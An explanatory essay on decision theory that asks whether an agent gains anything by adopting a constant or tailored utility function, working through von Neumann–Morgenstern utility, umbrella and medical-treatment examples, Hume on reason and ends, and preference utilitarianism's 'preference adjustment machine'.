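# Utility functions that describe an agent's values and utility functions chosen because they are easy to maximise

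## What a utility function is, and why an easy one seems tempting

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices, especially how an agent (usually a person) should choose when unsure what each action will lead to. In the orthodox theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The utility function represents the agent's values by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It may seem, then, that an agent could succeed at once by adopting a function that gives every outcome a high number. Whether this works depends on what the numbers represent and where they come from.

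### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a long walk in uncertain weather. The walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but she would rather have it if it rains. She can end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying the umbrella, or wet.

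An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. The open textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red one more or less at random, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap. If the outcomes list only which mug she owns, her choices look inconsistent, because she ranked the mugs equally and so should prefer the blue mug plus £1 to the red one. If she also cares about not giving up something that is already hers, the outcomes should include that too, and her choices are then consistent.

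A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above, below or level with another. An agent who ranks two things level is indifferent between them. Preferences need not be selfish or limited to goods and services. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the 2008 election, or that Apple stock double in value.

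A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home amounts to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = P(o₁) × u(o₁) + P(o₂) × u(o₂) + …

Here P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does the act, and u(o) is the utility of o. Suppose the walker's utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet.

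| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

She should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The rule's advice therefore depends on more than the ranking of outcomes, and something has to make 10, 5 and 0, rather than 8, 4 and 2, the right numbers for this walker.

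Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists that included Vilfredo Pareto doubted that anything could determine the exact numbers in a person's utility function. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells their argument, choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and they reveal only an order. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 0 and −8. If choices revealed only an order, the advice to maximise expected utility would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. It uses an agent's preferences between lotteries, which carry much more information about utility than preferences between sure things.

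### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write A ≽ B for "the agent ranks A at least as high as B", A ≻ B for "the agent ranks A strictly above B", and A ∼ B for indifference. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on preferences are these:

- Completeness. The agent can compare any two things. For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if she is indifferent).
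- Transitivity. The rankings line up. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity. Whatever lies between a better thing and a worse one is level with some lottery over the two. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.
- Independence. Mixing the same third thing into two options, with the same probability, does not change their ranking. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

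The "if and only if" in the last condition is necessary. If the condition ran only from left to right, it would allow a person who prefers tea to water but is indifferent between tea and any lottery over the two, however small its chance of tea. No expected-utility calculation describes that person's preferences. The conditions also implicitly assume that the agent cares only about the final odds, so a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same final odds.

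The best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences would meet the transitivity condition is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, but ranks A strictly above C. Suppose she starts with A. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little money to exchange C for A. Each trade fits her preferences, but she ends up with A again and less money.

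Most people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being hit by a car. Yet continuity strikes many people as wrong at first, because they think nobody would accept any probability of death for the chance of gaining $10. Independence rests on the idea that if two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, that prize gives no reason to favour either of them. People break this condition in some famous experiments, often without seeming irrational.

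Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a utility function. The preferences come first, and the function is derived from them. As Fishburn put it in a survey of utility theories, the theorems show how to turn an assumed structure of preferences into a corresponding structure of numbers. The agent need not have numbers in her head or want a high score. If she wants to stay dry, the numbers summarise how much she would risk for it.

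This can sound circular, since an agent whose utilities come from her preferences will naturally maximise them. The textbook's answer is that the method can fail. Someone who ranks b above c and c above a, yet prefers c for sure to every lottery over a and b, violates continuity, and no utility function describes her preferences. So the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility has real content, namely that rational preferences meet the conditions. Several philosophers add that an agent whom a theorist can represent with a utility function need not have one in any deeper sense, because other, less tidy representations may fit the same preferences.

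### Building a function from a person's answers

A worked example makes the theorem easier to trust. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, a person choosing between three holiday destinations prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, so u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, but we still need to find a value for Bangkok.

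We can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose she takes Bangkok when the lottery gives a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff, but takes the lottery when the chance is 90 per cent. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some probability p in between. If p is 3/4, the lottery has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, and because she is indifferent, u(Bangkok) = 3/4 too. In general, the middle outcome's utility is p. If she had been willing to swap Bangkok for a lottery with only a one-in-five chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been at most 1/5, and she would have considered it only a small improvement on Amsterdam.

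On this scale, a utility of 3/4 means that the outcome is as good, to this person, as a three-quarters chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. This is also why it is right to average utilities. Suppose a lottery gives her a half chance of Bangkok and a half chance of Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with the lottery she ranks level with it, which gives her a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three destinations reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, so she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

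The scale can also include options outside the original range. If she finds a fourth destination that she prefers to Cardiff, and she is indifferent between Cardiff for sure and an even chance of the new place or Amsterdam, then the new place has utility 2, because the average of 2 and Amsterdam's 0 is Cardiff's 1.

The procedure doesn't work for someone who ranks all the destinations equally, because they have no best and worst to mark as 1 and 0. A function for that person is still easy to write down, since any number will do as long as every destination gets the same one.

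### How much of the number is real

Nothing forced the choice of 0 and 1. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, three quarters of the way up. The new function is the old one times 4, plus 1. This is a positive affine transformation: multiply all utilities by one positive number and add a constant. It leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1 and so

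expected value of (a × u + b) = a × EU + b.

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected utility. No other change always preserves this ranking, because once we assign numbers to two outcomes the agent doesn't rank equally, her preferences between lotteries determine all the other numbers.

Temperature works the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so it means nothing to call one day "twice as warm" as another. Changing the scale does preserve the relative sizes of the differences between temperatures. The walker's two sets of utilities differ in these relative sizes. On 10, 5 and 0, being dry but encumbered lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so she would swap it for a gamble between those two if the chance of the best were better than even. On 8, 4 and 2, it lies only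 a third of the way up, so a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best would be just as good. The two sets therefore describe walkers with different preferences between lotteries, which explains why they make different choices about the umbrella.

### Utility and satisfaction

The word "utility" suggests an amount of something pleasant, and for a long time writers meant roughly that. According to the encyclopedia article *Utility*, Galiani defined it in 1750 as a thing's capacity to bring us happiness. Jeremy Bentham defined it as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", and he and later utilitarians treated it as a measure of pleasure or happiness. Utility in this sense is an experience or a cause of one, and a person can have more or less of it without comparing any two things.

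Utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense represents an agent's preferences, not how satisfied she feels. A mother who chooses hardship for her children's sake, or a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, gives higher utility to the outcome in which she suffers. Even for people who care only about their own enjoyment, the numbers do not measure how much of it they get. Imagine a second holidaymaker with the same order of preference and the same 3/4 for Bangkok. One of the two might be thrilled by Cardiff while the other finds it merely the least bad option, yet they have the same utility function because they have the same preferences. For the same reason, if Alice's utility for something is 10 and Bob's is 5, that is no evidence that Alice would enjoy it more.

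Economists kept the old word for the new function, and the two senses have been hard to keep apart. Leonard Savage, who extended the theory in 1954 to choices in which the agent isn't given the probabilities, warned against confusing the new function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". *Expected utility* (2002) quotes this warning along with Kenneth Arrow's verdict that measurable utility under certainty was "a meaningless concept".

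### The puzzle

Suppose the walker's utility function instead gives every outcome the number 1. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and so does leaving it at home or doing anything else. Since no act scores higher than 1, she maximises expected utility whatever she does, and she doesn't need to check the weather forecast. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is called a constant utility function.

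A less uniform utility function also makes it impossible for the walker to fail. After seeing what she does, we can assign 1 to the outcome in which she does exactly that and 0 to all the others. This is a tailored utility function, which gives the top score to whatever the agent does.

The theory seems to leave little room to object to an easy utility function. It is a minimal account of rationality that deliberately sets aside which desires are appropriate and considers only how preferences fit together. An agent who ranks everything equally meets all four of its conditions. She can compare any two things, her rankings never run in a circle, and any probability satisfies continuity. A constant function is therefore a valid utility function for her. The usual approach requires estimating probabilities and weighing awkward comparisons, and a walker who does all this may still get wet. If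 rationality means maximising a number, it is tempting to use a function that is always at its maximum.

### What "choosing a utility function" can mean

A lot hangs on the word "use". People who talk of choosing a utility function may be doing any of three quite different things.

They may be describing their values. The person who works through the holiday questions and settles on 3/4 for Bangkok has picked a number, but she can get it wrong. With the tickets in front of her, she might turn down a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff. On the standard view, "choosing" a utility function means describing what the agent already prefers. If the walker offers the constant function as a description, she is claiming that she does not mind whether she gets wet.

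Or they may be changing their values. Some choices predictably alter what a person wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of having to order tonight's drinks in advance. Sober, you prefer one drink to none or two, but once you have had one, you often prefer to have another. One utility function can accurately describe you now and another can accurately describe you after the first drink, and your order helps determine which one you end up with. In this sense, adopting the constant function means trying to become someone who is indifferent between rain and shine.

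The remaining possibility is that they are picking a simplified model of their values to calculate with. The theorem proves that a utility function exists, but as LaValle points out in *Constructing a utility function* (2020), this does not provide a systematic way to construct one. Designers mostly proceed by trial and error, repeatedly checking the function against the preferences. He writes that in the vast majority of applications, people make up their functions without regard to the theory, and he warns against putting too much confidence in the "optimal" decisions that result. For example, a traveller who scores destinations by hours of sunshine may know that she also cares about food and old friends. She has kept her preferences and accepted some error to make the calculation easier. The constant function is the easiest model to use, since it requires no calculation.

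## The standard view: the function reports what the agent already prefers

The standard answer to the puzzle is that a utility function describes preferences the agent already has, and is correct only if it matches them. An agent can't get more of what she wants by writing down a different function, any more than she can grow taller by writing down a different height. Four separate arguments support this answer, so a critic has to respond to all four.

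### A constant function is false of anyone who prefers anything

A function u describes an agent's preferences correctly if, for any A and B,

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

If u gives every outcome the number 1, then u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(A) for every pair of outcomes A and B. The agent therefore ranks each at least as high as the other, which means she is indifferent between them. So a constant function accurately describes only an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. If the walker even slightly prefers being dry to being wet, her function has to give "dry" the higher number.

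The walker can choose any numbers that represent her preferences. *Rationality in Economics* suggests that economists might have caused less confusion by talking about classes of equivalent functions, where two functions are equivalent if they represent the same ranking. She can use any function in her class, but her preferences determine the class. For choices between lotteries, the class contains every function au + b where a is positive. If she multiplies 10, 5 and 0 by a thousandth, the results (0.01, 0.005 and 0) still represent the same preferences. She could get a constant function only by multiplying by zero, and that function would no longer show which options she prefers.

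A utility function that is easy to maximise may look attractive because "utility" used to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists who used the word in that sense derived preference from utility, so that someone prefers X to Y if X gives them more pleasure. On that theory, a person who found a way to get more utility from the same outcomes would have gained something. Wanting to raise one's utility by changing the function makes sense only if utility is still a quantity that a person wants more of, as pleasure is.

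Choosing the constant function for its convenience is also self-defeating. Someone who likes it because it spares her awkward comparisons prefers less effort to more. Effort therefore belongs in the description of her outcomes, and those with less of it rank higher. The constant function misdescribes her preferences because it ranks an easy afternoon and a laborious one equally.

The same argument works against the tailored function if we also assume that a preference is more than a choice. Suppose the walker leaves her umbrella at home, gets soaked and wishes she had brought it. If she now gives getting soaked the top score, she records a preference she never had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports that most philosophers and decision theorists accept the assumption about preferences, and think of them as judgements that explain choices. Some economists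 don't, which makes the tailored function harder for them to rule out.

### It gives no help in choosing

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that telling an agent to maximise expected utility amounts to telling her to do something she wants to do at least as much as any alternative, which sounds almost trivial. If her utility function is constant, every act meets this standard, whether she takes the umbrella, leaves it, or lies down in the road.

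A tie between some of the options is harmless. Emily ranked the red mug and the blue mug equally, so she could pick either without giving up anything she cared about. The constant function, however, ranks every option equally. The walker could keep it and break ties by doing whatever appeals to her most, but then she would be choosing by her preferences, and the function would play no part in the decision.

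An agent whose preferences run in a circle also gets no guidance, because for each option there is another that she would rather have. The totally indifferent agent has the opposite problem, since she can't object to any option. A money pump leaves the agent with circular preferences with less money, which is worse by her own ranking. The indifferent agent is safe from the pump only because nothing that happens to her could count as a loss by her ranking, even if a trader persuaded her to swap her house for a postage stamp.

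The constant function makes evidence worthless too. Decision theorists put a value on evidence by comparing two expected utilities, that of looking first and then choosing, and that of choosing straight away. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory cites a theorem that Good proved in 1967: an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. Take the walker with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a 0.6 chance of rain. Without a forecast, her best act is to take the umbrella, which scores 5. With a perfect forecast, she would take the umbrella when rain was coming and leave it at home otherwise, so her expected utility before hearing the forecast is

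0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

The forecast is worth 2 to her, a fifth of the difference in utility between getting wet and the best outcome. Under the constant function she expects 1 with or without the forecast, so it is worth nothing. She can skip it, which seemed to be an advantage of the constant function, only because she no longer cares whether she gets wet.

### Its maximum is not an achievement

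If the walker multiplies all her utilities by 1,000, the expected utility of taking the umbrella rises from 5 to 5,000. But the larger number doesn't make her any better off, because she is still dry and carrying an umbrella, as she was before.

The constant function's perfect score is just as meaningless. A function that assigns 1 to everything represents the same indifference as one that assigns 0 or −50. And since a constant function has only one value, an agent who adopts it always gets both the best and the worst possible score.

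To claim that she gained by switching, the walker would have to compare her score on the old function with her score on the new one. She had 5 and now has 1, which looks like a loss. If she had chosen a constant of 1,000, it would look like a gain, though her new preferences would be the same. The theory provides no common scale for the two scores. The entry on decision theory explains that, without further assumptions, an option's utility has meaning only relative to the utilities of other options for the same agent. Comparing the walker before and after a change of preferences is therefore no easier than comparing the two holidaymakers, who had the same utility function even if Cardiff thrilled only one of them.

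It might seem that she could fix a common scale by convention, by setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on both functions. The formula for this is

(u(o) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

For a constant function it gives 0/0, so the usual convention fails in exactly the case where she needs it. She could instead add another measure, such as how happy she is before and after. That might be worth measuring, but then she is claiming to be happier, and she needs evidence about happiness to support that claim.

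The orthodox theory allows for an idea of doing well. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the aim of welfare economics as helping people to move up their preference ranking. The patient who recovers and the walker who stays dry have moved up. An agent who ranks all outcomes equally cannot move up. Some philosophers hold that satisfying preferences is what matters, even when a person does it by changing what she prefers, but they need an argument from outside expected utility theory.

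### Adopting it is an act, and she judges acts by the preferences she has

Someone could accept all of this and still want the function that is easy to maximise. She might admit that it doesn't describe her preferences today and propose to make it accurate by becoming indifferent. This would change her preferences, not just the numbers that represent them. But trying to become indifferent is an act with consequences, and she can evaluate it like any other.

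Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 1 to a cure, 0.6 to partial recovery and 0 to no recovery. Treatment A has a 70 per cent chance of curing her and otherwise leads to no recovery. Treatment B guarantees partial recovery. If she does nothing, she won't recover. She could also take a drug that would make her indifferent between all outcomes. She would then choose between A, B and doing nothing at random, with equal probability.

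| Option | Chance of cure | Chance of partial recovery | Chance of no recovery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Treatment B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Take the drug, then pick at random | 23.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 0.43 |

The last row follows from the other three. If she took the drug, she would end up with treatment A a third of the time, so her chance of a cure is a third of 70 per cent, and the other chances are calculated the same way. The drug's expected utility is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.43, which is better than doing nothing but worse than either treatment. She should decline it and choose A.

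If she uses the function she has when she decides, the drug is a roundabout way of getting one of the three options, with a large risk of getting the worst. Every option would score 1 after the drug, but it would be a mistake to treat that as better than 0.7, because the two numbers come from functions that have no common scale.

The result doesn't depend on the assumption that she would pick with equal chances. Suppose she would pick A with probability a, B with probability b, and nothing with whatever probability remains. Then the drug scores

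a × 0.7 + b × 0.6,

which is an average of 0.7, 0.6 and 0, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If she were certain to pick A after taking the drug, it would score 0.7 and tie with choosing A now. So unless the drug brings something else that she values, it can never do better than her best ordinary option.

She also would not be glad afterwards that she had taken the drug. Her utility function would then be constant, so she would be indifferent between all options, including taking the drug and refusing it. Before the drug she ranks treatment A higher, so she does not prefer having taken the drug at either time.

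The argument assumes that she judges the change by her current function. Most people would accept this for the patient without much thought, but some philosophers dispute it, and theorems about agents that rewrite their own functions have to include it as an explicit premise.

### The objection that she would be content

A natural objection is that the arithmetic leaves out the patient's peace of mind. After taking the drug, she wouldn't be troubled by the thought of not recovering, and she would have no anxious nights before the operation. It seems perverse to say she has made a mistake when she will never regret her choice.

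If she values contentment, however, her current utility function already includes it. She can assign a higher utility to "no recovery, and at peace with it" than to "no recovery, and miserable". Suppose that contentment adds 0.1 to the utility of each outcome, which means that she would accept a ten-percentage-point lower chance of a cure to have it. The drug then scores about 0.53, and treatment A is still better. The drug becomes the better choice once contentment adds more than about 0.27.

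On the standard view, a patient who badly wants peace of mind may have good reason to take the drug. But she would be taking it for something she wants now, and she would weigh that peace of mind against her chance of a cure. The perfect score she would have afterwards doesn't count for or against taking it. If she can commit herself to treatment A before taking the drug, she should, because at a value of 0.3 this raises her expected utility from 0.73 to 1.

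The objection also confuses contentment, which is a feeling, with indifference, which is a way of ranking things. A drug that removed all her preferences would leave her with no preference for being content over being in despair. If she wants peace of mind, she would do better with a drug that calmed her and left her preferences alone. She could then choose treatment A calmly and get everything the first drug offered, with a better chance of a cure.

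One could still object that her future contentment counts in favour of the drug even if she doesn't care about it now. That may be true of what is good for her, but the claim in the puzzle is different. The objection also supports the calming drug at least as strongly as the drug that makes her indifferent.

### Hume on reason and ends

The standard view's treatment of ends comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Philosophers had long praised people for letting reason rule their passions, Hume's word for desires and emotions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act or oppose a passion.

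Hume starts by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. One concerns abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The other concerns causes and effects. If I expect something to hurt me, I feel an aversion to it, and when I work out what would cause or prevent it, my feelings extend to those things too. In both cases desire motivates the action and reasoning only directs it. Hume adds that it could never concern us to know what causes what if we were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. The walker with a constant function has this indifference when she hears the forecast.

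Hume argues that only an opposing impulse can hold back a desire, and that reason can't do this because it has no impulse of its own. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also argues that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world. A belief is false if the world isn't the way the belief represents it. But my anger no more refers to some other object than my being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so nothing about the world can contradict it.

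This leaves only two ways in which someone can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the belief is unreasonable rather than the passion. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I stop wanting it. But if no false belief is involved, the passion is not contrary to reason. Hume's examples are preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, and choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

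Modern decision theorists have made much the same claim about their own subject. Schmidtz collects several examples in *Choosing Ends*, a chapter that later argues against this restriction. Michael Resnik wrote in 1987 that individual decision theory ranks none of the goals of suicide, sadism, missionary work and getting rich above the others on moral or rational grounds. David Gauthier wrote in 1986 that "the theory of rational choice disclaims all concern with the ends of action".

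The modern theory is stricter than Hume about consistency. According to the entry on decision theory, it appears to require that an agent's preferences be consistent with each other, and that she prefer the means that she expects, on average, to serve her ends. Hume's two faults cover only poor means and false beliefs, so in this passage he has no complaint against someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither Hume nor the modern theory requires an agent to want any particular thing.

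On Hume's view, nobody can justify the constant function to the patient by reasoning alone. The argument that she would be easy to satisfy if she wanted nothing will move her only if she already wants an easier life. Hume's account of calm desires also explains why the proposal might sound rational. Some desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. A patient who finds it "only rational" to stop caring may have a calm desire for tranquillity, which belongs in her utility function alongside her desire to recover.

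But the same position means that the decision theorist can't call total indifference irrational. If it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, it can't be irrational to have no preference between them. The objection to the constant function must therefore be that it misdescribes the agent's preferences, or that she would rather not become someone it describes correctly.

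### Whether preferences can be mistaken

The argument that a passion can't be contrary to reason depends on the claim that passions represent nothing. But most philosophers and decision theorists now think of a preference as a judgement that one thing is better or more desirable than another, and judgements can usually be wrong. Some philosophers go further and hold that a rational choice aims at what is actually good, whatever the agent prefers.

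David Lewis tried to use expected utility theory to defend Hume. In papers of 1988 and 1996, he argued against the view that an agent's desire for something is necessarily tied to her belief about how good it is. He claimed to prove that such an agent would become incoherent as her beliefs changed. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory lists several replies. John Broome and others have formulated versions of the view that avoid this result, while Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argue that the proof relies on a false assumption. The formal theory doesn't appear to settle the question, so an orthodox decision theorist can take either side.

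Even if preferences can be mistaken, this gives an agent very little reason to adopt the constant function. She would have reason to become indifferent if she discovered that all outcomes were equally good, but the fact that a function is easy to maximise is no evidence that they are. If a cure really is better than no recovery, the patient who takes the drug replaces a correct judgement with an incorrect one.

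### Agents with no preferences

The constant function may accurately describe some agents. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest but won't bet on it, because he is indifferent among all things. In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) is inclined to think that a state with no preferences at all is conceivable, and he finds no obvious contradiction in the description. He also discusses a common first reaction, that such a monk is impossible because he would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins.

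The monk was meant as a problem for philosophers who explain belief in terms of preference. On a simple version of their approach, the strength of an agent's belief in p depends on how she values a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise:

P(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

If the bet's utility is two thirds of the way from her utility for $0 to her utility for $1, she believes p to degree 2/3. The monk assigns everything the same utility, so the formula gives 0/0. Elliott concludes that this refutes only accounts that reduce an agent's beliefs to her current preferences. The monk can still know what is on the other side of the valley and what each of his acts would lead to, but he has no reason to choose one act over another.

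Savage excluded agents like the monk from his theorem by assuming that the agent prefers at least one act to another. He needed this because he inferred an agent's beliefs from her preferences between bets, but the entry on decision theory suggests that the assumption is not really a requirement of rationality. So the monk isn't irrational under the theory, but he can't use it to decide what to do, since every act is permissible for him.

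An agent could also lack preferences because it hasn't compared the options at all. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a person who can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. She has no ranking of the two losses, not even as equally bad. Sometimes a person in this position forms a ranking once she learns more or thinks harder. Sometimes she could form any of several rankings, and nothing about her determines which. Sometimes the considerations on each side are so different that she can't rank the options at all.

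Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists allow such gaps, as long as the agent could fill them in without breaking any of the other conditions. An agent that had made no comparisons would pass this test, because any consistent ranking would complete its preferences. Two of the arguments against the constant function would then no longer apply, because the agent would have no preference that could make the function false and no current function by which to judge the choice. The agent could fill the gaps with total indifference, with a ranking that puts a cure above no recovery, or with one that doesn't, and expected utility theory doesn't favour any of these.

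## The view that satisfying preferences is what matters, even by changing them

The standard view treats a utility function as a description of an agent's values, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting it. But for someone who thinks a satisfied preference is good in itself, the amount of preference satisfaction is a real quantity to increase, and changing what people want looks like one way to increase it.

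One such theory, preference utilitarianism, holds that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. It rests on the ideas that we morally ought to make people's lives go as well as possible, and that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, works out what the theory would allow. In this theory, my preference that p is satisfied whenever p is true, whether or not I know about it or feel any better. If I want my old school to stay open and it does, my preference is satisfied even if I have moved abroad and never hear the news.

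### Two ways to satisfy a preference

A preference is satisfied when the facts match it, so we can satisfy someone's preferences by changing the facts or by changing the preferences. Suppose Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple. We can give her an apple, or we can get her to prefer the banana. Zinke adds a grimmer example in which Ben is starving, and we can either feed him or make him want to die. Preference utilitarianism counts only the amount of satisfaction and doesn't specify how to produce it, although people usually read it as recommending the apple and the food. Zinke defends a version that allows both methods, which she calls liberal preference utilitarianism.

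Comparing the two methods requires a way to add up fulfilled and unfulfilled desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes one in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix on self-interest. He explains that "summative" theories give a positive number to each desire that a person fulfils and a negative number to each one that she doesn't, with larger numbers for stronger desires. Suppose that, for the patient in the previous section, the desire for a cure has strength 10.

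| What happens | What she wants afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She stays ill | A cure, with strength 10 | −10 |
| A treatment cures her | A cure, with strength 10 | +10 |
| She stays ill and takes the drug that makes her indifferent | Nothing | 0 |
| She stays ill and takes a drug that makes her want to be ill | Illness, with strength 10 | +10 |
| She stays ill and takes a stronger version of that drug | Illness, with strength 20 | +20 |

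The drug that makes her indifferent removes her frustration but leaves her no preferences to satisfy, so this view gives no special support to the constant function. It supports wanting whatever one is going to get. This preference is close to the tailored function, which gives the top score to whatever the agent does. The difference is that a drug that gave her this preference would make the function describe what she actually values.

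On this view, the option in the last row is better than the cure only if her desire after the drug really is stronger than her desire before it. Expected utility theory has no common scale for comparing the two, so the view needs a separate measure of how strongly people want things.

### Preferences worth changing

In Zinke's first case for changing preferences, your teenage daughter Ann deeply wants to be the next big pop star, but she has a terrible voice that no singing lessons will fix. If you want her preferences to be satisfied, you will have to change them, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk. In the second case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and they won't go separately, so no holiday will satisfy them both unless one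 of them changes their preference.

Most people would agree with Zinke about what to do in these cases, but the standard view can explain them too. Ann and Ben both want a happy holiday together, so each already has a reason to try to like the other's choice. The daughter presumably wants a life she enjoys as well as a career in pop. If their current preferences favour the change, we don't need to assume that satisfaction is equally good however we produce it.

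*An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (Heathwood 2020) gives a further case against counting only existing preferences. A diner has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, though he would love it, and prefers his usual food, which barely excites him. If only his current desires counted, the usual meal would be better for him, which Heathwood finds implausible. Whether something is good for a person seems to depend partly on whether he would want it once he had it.

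### Higher-order preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call higher-order preferences. Ann may want to be a pop star and want nobody to change her mind about it. Changing the first preference would then frustrate the second. If people feel strongly about keeping their wants, changing those wants will usually lower total satisfaction.

Zinke replies that we only need to change the preferences in the right order, starting with the one that protects the others. Once Ann no longer minds whether people put her off pop music, putting her off it frustrates none of her preferences. If she has an infinite hierarchy of protective preferences, each protecting the one below, we should change them all at once. Zinke admits that this can't deal with a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. Such a preference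 has no place in the hierarchy, and changing it violates it. But it is only one preference, and satisfying enough others could outweigh violating it.

Her reply assumes that a preference stops counting once it is gone, and Parfit gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a father wants to have been a good parent, but his mistakes ruin his children's lives after he has lost touch with them. If this is bad for him although he never finds out, Parfit argues, it must also be bad for him if it happens after his death. If events can frustrate a dead man's wish, they can presumably also frustrate a wish that someone has erased. That would give us a stronger reason against interfering with Ann, but it wouldn't rule it out, because we could still make up for the loss by giving her enough strong new preferences.

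### The preference adjustment machine

If new preferences can outweigh old ones, we could trivially maximise satisfaction by deleting every preference that the world doesn't satisfy and creating the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, we could make Ann long for it to be even. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, we could make her care deeply that it did.

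Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that makes anyone who plugs in want the world to be exactly as it is. If everybody plugged in, total satisfaction would be as high as possible for the people who exist. So liberal preference utilitarianism implies that each of us should plug in and plug in everyone else too. Zinke finds this hard to accept, but she says that readers who don't can keep the theory as it stands.

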